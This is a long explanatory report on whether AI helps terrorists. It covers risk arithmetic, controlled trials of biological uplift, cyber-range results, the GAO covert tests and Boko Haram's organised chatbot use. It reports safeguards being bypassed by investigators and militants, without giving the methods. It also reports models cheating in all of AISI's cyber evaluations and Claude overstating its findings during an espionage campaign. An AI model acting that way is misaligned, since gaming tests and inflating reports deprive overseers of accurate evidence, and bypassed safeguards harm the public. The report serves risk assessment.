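AI can also help at many stages of an attack. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026), which discusses an AI model used to design proteins, describes a biological attack as a chain of seven steps, from intention to release, that the attacker must complete. Suppose an attacker who already has the intention has a 50 per cent chance at each of the other six steps. The chance of completing them all is about 1.6 per cent. If AI made one step certain, that chance would only double, to about 3 per cent. If AI instead raised the chance at every step to 70 per cent, the attacker would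 succeed about 12 per cent of the time.

Modest help with every step can therefore matter more than complete help with one. Evaluators who test each step separately might find nothing alarming and still miss a large overall effect. But if nearly everyone fails at a particular step and AI can't make it easier, the overall chance of success stays low however much help the attacker gets with the others.

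### Routes to a global catastrophe

The last premise is that one successful attack may be enough to cause a global catastrophe. With most weapons it would not be, because the damage depends on how much of the weapon an attacker can make and deliver. A chemical weapon, for example, does not reproduce, so a group would need enormous quantities to cause anywhere near the 10 million deaths that Bostrom and Ćirković give as an example of a global catastrophe. Writers on the subject discuss three main ways around this limit, and in each the damage can keep growing after the attackers have finished.

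The first is a pandemic. A contagious pathogen copies itself, so a small release could in principle spread around the world. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of the omicron variant of COVID-19, which infected a quarter of the United States and half of Europe within 100 days after scientists detected and sequenced it. A disease that killed 1 per cent of the people it infected would have to infect a billion to kill 10 million. COVID-19 did damage on this scale without any attacker. The lockdowns also caused a global recession, so an outbreak could pass the $10 trillion economic marker with fewer deaths.

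An attacker would need a disease that spreads well and kills, which is much harder to produce than a poison or a microbe that harms only those exposed to it. The two agents that Aum seriously worked on do not normally spread from person to person, so the cult could not have started a pandemic with them even if its weapons had worked.

The second route is the simultaneous failure of infrastructure in many countries. The economic marker of $10 trillion is roughly a month of world output, and about a thousand times the damage done by NotPetya. In 2018 Brundage and colleagues imagined an AI-assisted epidemic of ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The epidemic infected hundreds of millions of devices and forced tens of millions of people to pay 300 euros each. Even 90 million such payments would total 27 billion euros, far below 1 per cent of the marker, not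 counting the cost of the disruption. In their scenario, the countermeasures also disabled millions of devices and caused outages around the world.

To reach the global threshold, an attack would probably have to keep electricity, payments or communications down in several large economies for weeks or months. That would be difficult because countries and companies use different systems, and engineers would start repairs at once. Recovery would be much slower if the attack did lasting physical damage to equipment or disabled a system on which many others depended. Such an attack could plausibly be a national disaster, but it is harder to see how a terrorist group could cause a global one, especially in terms of deaths.

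The third route is a war between nuclear states. According to *Superintelligence Strategy*, AI could make cyberattacks harder to trace, which would complicate a government's response and raise the risk of escalation between great powers. AI would also give terrorists better ways to impersonate others and to hide when attempting the kind of provocation that Kallenborn and Ackerman considered.

Terrorists could try to provoke a nuclear launch by creating a false belief that war had begun, but they could not control how the people with the weapons responded. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a Soviet submarine that was out of radio contact during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 while American warships dropped small depth charges near it. Its crew did not know whether a war had begun. The captain and the political officer agreed to fire a nuclear torpedo, but Vasili Arkhipov, the commander of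 the flotilla, happened to be on board and talked the captain out of it.

A pandemic is the most plausible of the three routes, because natural diseases have already killed on this scale and no government has to make a disastrous decision. A nuclear war could do even more damage, but terrorists could probably trigger one only during a crisis they had not created.

### The Belfer Center's pre-mortem

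In October 2026, Harvard's Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*. A pre-mortem is an exercise in which people imagine that something has gone badly wrong and work out how it could have happened. This one examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. It ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may occur.

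Pazzanese (2026), in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, interviewed the computer scientist Stephen Casper, a co-author of the pre-mortem, for the Harvard Gazette. Casper explained that the pre-mortem counts an attack as major if it passes the thresholds in some AI laws, including California's, so 51 deaths would be enough. The pre-mortem is therefore about an event that could happen long before a global catastrophe, or without one following. Casper hopes the paper will help prevent the first attack or, failing that, lead to a better-informed discussion that prevents a second or third.

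Developers' choices matter most when they release a model's weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that developers cannot revise some design and training decisions after release. It advises them to estimate the "safety gap" beforehand, meaning the difference in dangerous abilities between the model with and without its safeguards.

A mistake adds much more risk if the developer cannot correct it. Using the invented numbers from earlier, suppose a hosted model raises the yearly risk from 0.1 to 1 per cent, and the developer notices and fixes the problem after a year. The risk over 20 years is then about 3 per cent, compared with 18 per cent if the model's weights are public and nobody can withdraw them.

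Careful developers can't prevent AI-enabled terrorism alone. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that when several research groups could release a dangerous system, the least cautious one may decide the outcome for everyone. Suppose ten developers have models with the same dangerous ability, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that release is safe. The chance that at least one releases its model is about 40 per cent.

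Distributors include the websites that host models and the people who modify and repost them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that people often modify and redistribute an open-weight model many times, in several legal jurisdictions. This makes it hard to find a good point to intervene. A website might assume that the original developer tested a model for dangerous abilities, even though someone has since altered it.

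Governments influence how careful AI companies have to be. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that states track advanced AI chips, protect model weights from theft and give companies incentives to detect misuse. Without these measures, much of the public's safety would depend on the least careful company.

In the interview, Casper said the first major attack will probably be biological, chemical or cyber, since those are the dangers that companies and government institutes mainly test for. He also expects the attackers to use either an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards.

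The first expectation is open to doubt, because the threats companies test for are weak evidence of what terrorists will do. According to *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026), the US Government Accountability Office reported in November 2026 that four leading chatbots had given its investigators viable plans for terrorist attacks, including bombings in American cities. Antonia Juelich, who co-wrote the pre-mortem, has interviewed former members of the Nigerian militant group Boko Haram about their use of AI. A bombing planned with a chatbot could easily kill more than 50 people without being a biological, chemical or cyber attack.

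The second expectation would be wrong if attackers succeeded with a well-protected closed model. But after a successful attack, people will be tempted to call any model's safeguards poor, so a fair test would require someone to rate the safeguards of leading models beforehand.

Investigators would also have to establish that AI made a real difference. They could ask the developer of a closed model for its logs, but with an open-weight model they may have no logs unless police recover the attackers' computers. The attacks that best fit Casper's second expectation could therefore be the hardest to recognise as AI-enabled.

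## What do tests show about AI's help with attacks?

Experiments can show, at least partly, whether AI gives would-be attackers the information and skill they lack. Researchers can't ethically ask volunteers to start an epidemic, so they use safer substitutes for an attack, such as sets of questions, written plans, harmless laboratory procedures or networks built to be hacked. How much we can learn about real attacks from a result depends on which parts of an attack the substitute leaves out.

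| Kind of test | What happens | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge test | A model answers a fixed set of questions | What the model knows compared with experts | Whether a person could use the answers |
| Expert red-teaming | Specialists play attackers, or question the model and judge its answers | Whether the model could help with planning | What goes wrong when someone carries out the plan |
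| Controlled trial | Organisers randomly assign people to work with or without AI | Uplift, as the difference between the groups | Usually secrecy, motive and the search for materials |
| Simulated network | A model attacks computers set up for the purpose | Whether the model can carry out a whole attack itself | Often, defenders who fight back |

Controlled trials measure uplift most directly, because access to AI is the only planned difference between the groups. But they are slow, and developers may release several better models before the results appear. Knowledge tests are quicker and cheaper, so there are many more of them, and people often read the scores as if they measured uplift.

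### Trials of written plans

RAND, an American research organisation, ran one of the earliest controlled studies. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest had 36 people, from novices to experts, play terrorists planning a biological attack in small teams. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had one of two AI models. Experts then scored the plans. Teams with one of the models scored slightly lower than the internet-only teams, and teams with the other scored slightly higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, so chance could easily explain both.

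The study had so few teams that it could have missed a moderate effect. The participants also used public versions of models from 2023, which refused some of their requests.

OpenAI ran a larger trial of GPT-4 at about the same time, with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. It gave the AI groups a research version of the model that refused less. AI raised the experts' accuracy scores more than the students', by 0.88 points compared with 0.25 on a ten-point scale, but these gains weren't statistically significant either.

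Later trials found clearer effects. With each major model, developers now publish a document called a system card, which describes the model's abilities and the tests it went through. In its card for Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, Anthropic reported that experts with the model did nearly twice as well on a written virology task as experts with only the internet. In its 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described a trial with 33 participants in which biologists with doctoral-level training wrote plans for a catastrophic biological scenario. Those with AI scored 0.64 on average, compared with 0.37 for those without it, a statistically significant difference. The graders still judged none of the plans fully viable.

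These studies used different tasks and scoring, so they can't show how fast uplift is growing. Anthropic was also reporting on its own products. But it is no longer reasonable to cite RAND's result as evidence that AI gives no help with planning. It is still unclear how much a better plan helps someone who then has to carry it out.

### High scores on knowledge tests

Götting and colleagues released the Virology Capabilities Test in 2025. Its 322 questions, many of which include images, cover problems that come up during virology experiments, making it harder and more practical than a textbook examination. Virologists with internet access averaged about 22 per cent on questions matched to their specialties, while OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44 per cent on the test. According to METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, o3 outperformed 94 per cent of the experts.

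The model still got more than half the questions wrong. An experienced virologist might notice a bad answer, but a beginner would probably act on it. The test questions are also well posed, use technical language and include the relevant details, while a beginner whose experiment has failed may not know which details are relevant.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested how much AI helps beginners with biology problems relevant to biosecurity. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots, and "in silico" means on a computer.) They gave novices eight sets of problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert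 scores.

This is strong evidence that AI can give novices specialist knowledge, though the tests involved no hands-on laboratory work. The models working alone often did better than the novices using them, which shows that the novices didn't make full use of what the models could provide. Either they asked poor questions or they didn't recognise correct answers.

### The Active Site laboratory trial

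The best evidence on practical work comes from Active Site, a research organisation. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes its trial of 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use AI as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Earlier laboratory trials had ten or fewer participants.

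The participants worked in a laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Together, these tasks resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The organisers set the goals but gave no instructions beyond safety training, and participants had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

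The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The results showed no sign that AI helped novices complete all three tasks.

The results for the separate tasks look somewhat better for AI. In the cell-growing task, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. It became significant when Hong and colleagues counted only people who had attended nearly every session. The AI group also succeeded about six days earlier on average. When the researchers divided the last four tasks into 22 smaller steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group reached each of 21 steps.

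Hong and colleagues then combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. AI could therefore have done anything from reducing the chance of success by about a quarter to more than doubling it.

So few people completed the central tasks that the trial was too small to settle whether AI helped. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19 per cent in the internet group and 40 per cent in the AI group, while outside experts and forecasters had expected 12 and 27 per cent. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. The failure to find a difference is therefore weak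 evidence against a modest effect and better evidence against a very large one. The specialists overestimated both how well beginners would do and how much AI would help them, which is a reason to be cautious about expert intuition.

In the previous section's invented calculation, risk rose tenfold because ten times as many attackers had the necessary skill. Nothing in the trial suggests that the models of mid-2025 have an effect that large for novices. Small gains at every step of an attack could still multiply. But for the three central tasks together, the researchers' model estimated a gain of only 1.3 times, with wide uncertainty, while multiplying the gains on each task would predict about 2.7 times.

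### Is practical skill still a barrier?

Novices with AI were four times as accurate as novices without it in tests done on a computer, but perhaps 1.4 times as successful in a laboratory. The two studies measured different things in different people, so these figures can't be compared exactly, but the gap is large enough to need explaining.

The usual explanation is tacit knowledge, which Danzig thought Aum's biologists lacked. The main objection to inferring danger from test scores is that such knowledge matters and a chatbot can't physically guide anyone's hands. Several findings from the Active Site trial support this objection. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because a video can show how a movement looks. The AI group's confidence in the models fell between the second week and the eighth, while the internet group became more convinced that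 AI would have helped them. Heavier AI users did no better at growing cells than lighter users.

Other findings from the same trial weaken that argument. More than half of the internet group managed to grow cells, and AI seemed to help most with this task, though it should have been one of the hardest for a beginner. It involves keeping samples free of contamination and judging their health by eye, which people traditionally learn from a mentor. Participants had much more trouble assembling DNA, because they needed correct sequences and the right materials, and the models often got these wrong. They lacked reliable information rather than manual skill, so better models could remove this obstacle. Hong and colleagues note that newer systems built for biology already make far fewer errors of this kind.

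"Tacit knowledge" probably covers several obstacles. A model could remove some by giving correct answers and others by explaining from a photograph what had gone wrong, although 40 per cent of the AI group in the trial never uploaded an image. Some practice will still be necessary, but eight weeks was enough for the nine people who finished the central tasks, five of them without AI.

A real attacker would also face difficulties that the trial left out. Active Site provided an equipped laboratory, stocked the materials and split the work into separate tasks, some of them simplified. Its participants could work openly and were in no danger from what they made. Someone working secretly with a dangerous organism would have none of these advantages. But an attacker might be more motivated than a paid volunteer, and could take longer than eight weeks or get help from friends. GovAI's *Five lessons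 from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, which draws on the Active Site trial, concludes that nobody yet knows whether such randomised controlled trials (RCTs) overstate or understate AI's effect in the real world.

The objection is weakest for trained biologists, who already have the practical skill. If AI mainly helps people who can recognise a good answer, as the OpenAI trial hinted, then a few malicious experts might gain more than many beginners. Laboratory trials have mostly studied beginners, so the best evidence on experts is about written plans. GovAI's article urges researchers to start piloting trials with experts now, and to run new trials about every six months to keep up with new models. According to the article, a shortage of people who can organise this work is a bigger obstacle than cost.

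A large effect in the laboratory would not raise the risk of an outbreak by the same amount. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked specialists and people with strong forecasting records how the risk would change if a future repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. They thought the chance of a human-caused outbreak would about double, presumably because an attacker needs more than laboratory skill. Their estimates of the biological risk moved closer together after they learned the results of the first trial and saw each other's forecasts. The trial may have given them useful evidence, but people also tend to move towards the group when they see what others think.

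The models in the trial are now more than a year old, and no comparable laboratory result exists for the leading models of late 2026. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published tests of one safeguard for open-weight protein models, which is to remove dangerous data before training. AISI found that this made the models safer and left their other abilities largely intact, but that the protection might not survive further training.

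### Simulated networks

Tests of hacking are much closer to real attacks. A cyberattack takes place on computers, so a model can carry it out itself instead of advising a person. Evaluators use a cyber range, a simulated network in which the model has to complete a long chain of steps to reach a goal, such as control of the whole network.

AISI's cyber range The Last Ones simulates a small, weakly defended company network and takes 32 steps to complete. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. According to AISI, it succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

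The institute then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, with help from the security company SpecterOps and a review by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Earlier ranges contained a weak path for the model to find, but Zero Energy had stronger security controls and no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reported that two OpenAI models had broken into it without human help. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the figures.

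| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, so its true success rate on this network is unlikely to be below about 78 per cent. Besides applying known tools, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired tools of their own. AISI had not seen this in its ranges before. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected Zero Energy to "hold for a lot longer".

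The test conditions favoured the attacker in several ways. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result shows what the models can do without them, not what a member of the public could get them to do. No defenders watched the network or tried to remove the intruder. A setup mistake also gave the models more initial access than the designers intended. In a real company, an alarm might have ended some runs within the first few hours, though many companies have weaker defences than Zero Energy and nobody on watch at night.

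Tests of this sort can also overstate or understate what models can do. In July 2026 AISI reported that models cheated in all of its cyber evaluations, which can make them look more capable than they are. It also found that limiting a model's computing power during a test can make it look less capable, and an attacker with money would have no reason to keep to the evaluator's limit.

Tests on real products have produced less dramatic results. The security company Irregular compared GPT-5.6 Sol with the newer GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges in finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success rose from 14 to 63 per cent on challenges labelled easy, from 15 to 30 per cent on medium ones and from 17 to 39 per cent on hard ones. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". Both did better on hard challenges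 than on medium ones, so the labels are evidently a poor guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model. Like AISI's results, these indicate that the newer model is much better, and they suggest that some well-protected targets are still out of its reach.

AISI said its results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for cyber ability, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. The price of a run would hardly matter to a terrorist group, whose obstacle would be getting such a model without its safeguards. Earlier in 2026, AISI found that the best open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months before them. If that gap held, an open-weight model as good at cyber tasks as GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, would appear between March and June 2027. AISI cautioned that its finding does not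 predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps in ability.

Zero Energy is evidence that AI can replace skilled intruders. But keeping the power off in several countries for weeks would take much more than breaking into one company.

### An espionage campaign run largely by AI

Hackers were already using AI in this way a year before the Zero Energy result. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations and had broken into a small number of them. The company estimated that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in at only a few important decisions. Claude sometimes overstated its findings or reported obtaining login details that did not work.

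Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) treats the campaign as the point at which AI went from assisting hackers to running attacks itself. It adds that suspected Chinese actors had reportedly used autonomous AI against several government organisations in an Asian country by mid-August 2026. Booz Allen, an American consultancy, sells cyber defence services and recommends that the United States spend heavily in this field, so its description of a "critical threshold" deserves some caution. Anthropic itself also produced the estimate of how much work AI did in 2025, and outsiders can't check it without the company's logs.

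The campaign provides more realistic evidence than the simulated networks because its targets were real and had not agreed to take part. But it is weaker evidence of uplift, because a state-backed group could probably have attacked the same organisations with human hackers. AI may have saved the group labour rather than given it a new ability. The same tool could make a bigger difference to a terrorist group with no hackers, provided its members knew which targets to choose and what to do once inside.

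Anthropic discovered the campaign by watching how customers were using Claude, then closed the accounts and told the organisations affected. No developer could have done this if the attackers had run an open-weight model.

### The GAO's covert tests

Terrorists seem most likely to want help with conventional attacks. In spring 2026, at the request of Senator Maggie Hassan, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested whether AI provides such help. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), made public in November, describes covert tests of four of the most widely used AI platforms: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok.

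GAO used two scenarios, a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. According to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), the investigators randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario and ran the test once on each. All four produced a plan in under 12 hours. The plans named specific targets and methods, and the two bombing plans also gave a date and time. The investigators checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including the commander of a big-city bomb squad, and judged all four feasible. The requests triggered safeguards on every platform, but the investigators bypassed them.

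None of the information was new, but GAO found that the platforms added speed by combining scattered facts into a workable plan within hours instead of weeks or months. People can easily overlook this kind of help if they ask only whether a model reveals a secret. Someone who could have found each fact separately might still have given up before fitting them together, or attracted attention by asking other people for advice.

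But GAO did not measure this uplift in a controlled trial. Its results include no team that tried to write the same plans without AI, so the comparison with weeks or months is a judgement. The investigators were professionals who knew what a useful plan should contain, and GAO acknowledges that the time needed could vary with the user's experience. GAO also ran the test only once per platform, and four successes out of four could happen even if the true success rate were only about half.

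The tests also covered only planning. Nobody bought materials, built a device or risked arrest, and many plots fail at those stages. Still, a plan brings an attacker closer to a bombing than to an epidemic, because the practical work of a bombing is much easier. But neither a single bombing nor an attack on a few substations could cause anything close to a global catastrophe.

Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, told GAO that they continually test their systems, update their safeguards and use several layers of security to catch wrongdoing, ABC News reports. All four also said they had improved their models and safeguards since the spring. These replies are credible, and the platforms did object to the investigators' requests, but the companies don't dispute that the tests succeeded. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of information technology and cybersecurity, acknowledged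 the companies' assurances but called misuse of the technology "a growing risk to our nation".

GAO withheld the details that might help an attacker, including which platform produced which plan, so customers and independent researchers can't tell whether one platform did worse than the others. It offered to share its findings with the companies on request so they can try to fix the weaknesses. Only another round of covert tests would show whether the improvements since the spring have worked.

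## What have terrorists done with AI so far?

In 2021 UNICRI and UNCCT published a study of how terrorists might use AI, with separate headings for 16 uses. Researchers had already documented some of these, and the study included others "despite the lack of evidence or literature". At the meeting of 27 experts that reviewed the study, 44 per cent thought terrorists' malicious use of AI "very likely" and 56 per cent "somewhat likely".

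The experts' prediction was right, but a single propaganda picture made with AI would have been enough to confirm it. The list of uses is a harder test of their prediction.

| Group of uses | What the UN study listed | What observers have reported since |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Denial-of-service attacks, malware, ransomware, password guessing, solving the puzzles that keep bots off websites, encryption and decryption | Mostly an aspiration at the end of 2025 |
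| Physical attacks | Self-driving vehicles, drones with face recognition, biological weapons aimed at people with particular genes | Requests for advice on remote-controlled vehicles, and interest in AI-enabled drones |
| Finance | Cloned voices, cryptocurrency trading | No case among those described below |
| Propaganda | Deepfakes and other manipulated content | Widespread use |
| Other tactics | Surveillance, fake online identities, morphed passports, tricking people online | Some reconnaissance |
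| No heading in the study | Advice from a chatbot on weapons, tactics and planning | The main use in preparing attacks |

On cyberattacks, Marcus Fowler, who once worked for the CIA and now heads the security company Darktrace Federal, said that militant groups were behind China, Russia and Iran, and that advanced uses of AI were still "aspirational" for them (Fortune, 2025). On physical attacks, an opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) says that Islamic State operatives have consulted AI about remote-controlled vehicles for delivering bombs, which are much simpler than the self-driving cars discussed in the UN study. Broekaert and Clarke note that the man who drove a truck into a New Orleans crowd in January 2025 had scouted the area with smart glasses. The glasses came with AI, but an ordinary camera would have recorded the same streets.

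The study's largest omission was the chatbot. The study was published more than a year before ChatGPT and dealt mostly with the possibility that terrorists would run specialised AI tools as part of an attack. Terrorists have mainly asked chatbots questions instead. But one of the experts' reasons for concern has held up well. They expected "democratization", meaning that people with little money or technical knowledge would gain access to a once-advanced technology.

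### Boko Haram's AI units

The most detailed evidence comes from north-east Nigeria, where Boko Haram has fought the state since 2009. The movement has split into two rival factions. Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP) is aligned with Islamic State, and Jama'at Ahl as-Sunnah lid-Da'wah wa'l-Jihad (JAS) is not.

Antonia Juelich published her study of both factions, *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI*, through a Cambridge University programme on 10 July 2026. She held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members in summer 2025 and early 2026. She had studied the group for almost a decade, which she said made the research possible, since people are generally reluctant to talk about the subject (MCAC, *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror*, 2026). HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* gives a full account of the study.

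The former members named six AI products: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. They said both factions had set up specialist units behind the front line to put questions to these systems. The units turned the answers into advice for commanders, trained other people and managed paid subscriptions, with help from contacts outside Nigeria who had links to Islamic State. Ordinary fighters generally couldn't use the tools, so they sent questions to a commander or a member of the unit, who consulted the AI and sent back an answer.

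Former ISWAP members described repeated sessions between 2023 and 2025 in which foreign operatives trained selected commanders in person and gave them laptops. About 30 to 50 leaders and chosen fighters from across the faction's territory attended one session. eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks* quotes a former militant who remembered trainers projecting the system onto a big screen. JAS members said they had also received training, through different jihadist contacts.

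The factions used AI before, during and after operations:

- Before an attack, they asked it to identify captured military equipment, find faults in weapons and improve explosive devices. One man said that its advice had made the group's bombs more powerful.
- During operations, they asked for advice on adjusting their tactics.
- Afterwards, they used it to work out what had gone wrong. A former fighter recalled that the group had once sent 200 men on an attack and lost 60. AI, he said, taught them that it sometimes makes sense to send only 20.

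Some requests were more mundane. According to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*, ISWAP used AI to work out how its motorcycles could jump the trenches that defenders dig around their positions. *Boko Haram’s AI Use Signals Wider Security Threat* also reports AI use for logistics and translating technical information.

Very little of this information appears to have been secret. Armies have long known that small, well-coordinated units can do better than a crowd, and many books and websites explain why. Someone with a good internet connection, fluent English and plenty of time could probably have found much of the rest. But search engines return general documents, and readers have to know the right terms and adapt what they find to their own situation. With AI, the fighters could describe a particular failed attack or broken weapon and get an answer about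 it. For a group with few engineers and few fluent readers of foreign manuals, this may have been more useful than any single fact.

AI may also have spared them some dangerous experiments. "Trial and error can kill you," one former fighter told Juelich, according to the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026). "AI gives you accuracy." A bomb-maker who avoids fatal mistakes can keep working and teach others, so this would be real uplift even if he could have found the same information elsewhere.

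### How much weight can the interviews bear?

The study relies on what people remember and choose to tell. Former militants may exaggerate the group's sophistication, credit AI with successes that came from experience, or play down their own part. People who agree to talk to a foreign researcher may also differ from those who refuse.

There are still reasons to take the accounts seriously. ADF Magazine describes the interviewees as mid-level commanders and technical specialists, who would have been well placed to know. Juelich spoke to each of them about twice on average, which gave her a chance to notice if a story changed. Members of two warring factions described similar arrangements. Breaking Defense says that Islamic State has circulated its own guide to AI tools among supporters, which makes it more believable that the organisation also sent people to teach the subject.

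ADF Magazine also says that the interviewees were last involved in 2024. If so, they would have known about training in 2025 only secondhand, and they were mostly describing models far weaker than those of late 2026 and safeguards that developers have since changed.

No one can show how the attacks would have gone without AI. Juelich did not try to measure how much it improved the group's abilities, and she does not claim that it enabled any attack that would otherwise have been impossible. Foreign jihadists have long brought Boko Haram weapons skills, drone knowledge and battlefield tactics, and she thinks AI know-how travels by the same routes. So if bombs became more powerful after foreign trainers visited, the improvement may have come from the chatbot or from the trainers. The lesson about smaller units is also hard to attribute to AI, because losing 60 men out of 200 would make most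 commanders reconsider their tactics even without AI advice.

Comparing commanders who had access to AI with those who did not would not reliably show its effect, because the factions gave access to selected leaders, who were probably more capable to begin with. Seized laptops and company logs would help much more, since they would show what the group asked, when, and what answers it got. But they could not show what the commanders would have done without AI.

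The factions assigned people to AI units, paid for subscriptions and restricted access, so their leaders must have thought the tools were useful. That is some evidence that they were, but terrorists can be wrong about such things, as Aum Shinrikyo was about its earthquake machine.

The interviews establish fairly well that an armed group adopted AI in an organised way and kept using it, which was new information. In June 2025 GNET (2025), a research network on extremism and technology, wrote that African terrorist groups used AI "with little sophistication", and cited ISWAP's use of it for editing videos and written messages. In May 2026 CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, still found limited evidence that generative AI was fundamentally changing terrorism. That judgement may well hold despite Juelich's study, because a group can use a tool every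 week without being transformed by it. The study casts more doubt on GNET's assessment. Most public evidence had come from militants' online posts, which readily show propaganda but not uses such as a commander asking AI about a jammed weapon.

Her findings also count against a reasonable guess by Jonathan Hall, Britain's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation. In 2025, according to Computer Weekly, he expected gains from generative AI to be incremental and probably more relevant to lone attackers than to organised groups, since a chatbot could replace the specialist a lone attacker doesn't know. Boko Haram is an organised group with its own specialists, and it still found uses for AI. Being organised may even have helped, because the group could free people to learn the tools properly and share what they learned. The interviews don't contradict Hall's expectation that the gains would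 be incremental.

### What the companies have said

According to the former members, the AI systems sometimes refused requests about weapons, explosives and attack planning, but trained users found ways around the refusals. Some requests were for general information that a developer might reasonably allow, while others were the kind that safeguards are meant to block.

*Boko Haram's AI Use Signals Wider Security Threat* reports that major technology companies say they have strengthened their protections against misuse, much as the four companies in the GAO tests said. This may be true, since Juelich did not test the group's methods against the latest safeguards. But the companies' statement is general and leaves out the most useful information, which is whether they have found the accounts her interviewees described, what the users received, and whether anyone still uses those accounts.

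The companies could probably answer some of this, because the units paid for subscriptions, and at least part of their use must have run on computers the developers control. Anthropic has published a detailed account of Chinese hackers' use of Claude, which shows that a developer can disclose such a case without helping the next attacker. If the factions also ran downloaded copies of an open-weight model, no company would have a record of that use.

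Better safeguards at one company may not be enough. *“Tell me how to make a bomb”* (2026), a review by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, cites a test in which Tech Against Terrorism put terrorism-related requests to 27 AI models. About a third gave answers that the testers judged helpful to terrorists. Juelich wants developers to test their systems against organised users who receive coaching and keep coming back, rather than one person trying once. That seems the right standard, given what her interviewees described.

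### People who plotted alone or in small cells

Outside war zones, most of the known cases involve individuals or small cells. LADbible's *Security expert issues chilling warning over how AI could be used* reports that in July 2025 Hall knew of only one case in which someone had discussed a planned attack with a chatbot. That was Jaswant Singh Chail, who went to Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. His chatbot, a companion app, gave him no technical help but did give him encouragement, which he could have got from a friend but not from a web search.

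The count has since grown. Thomas Renard, Joana Cook and Uljana Vlagyimirova, who wrote the ICCT review, identified at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the beginning of 2025, or roughly one every two months. They excluded people who only made propaganda and focused on whether AI played a part in preparing violence.

The count of eleven AI-assisted plots is a minimum, because police do not always say what they found on a suspect's phone. But more than a billion people now use AI, so investigators should expect to find chatbot conversations on many suspects' devices, as they find web searches. Some of the increase must be due to the spread of the technology, and some to police having learned to look for its use. The count also does not show whether the plots would have been less dangerous without AI.

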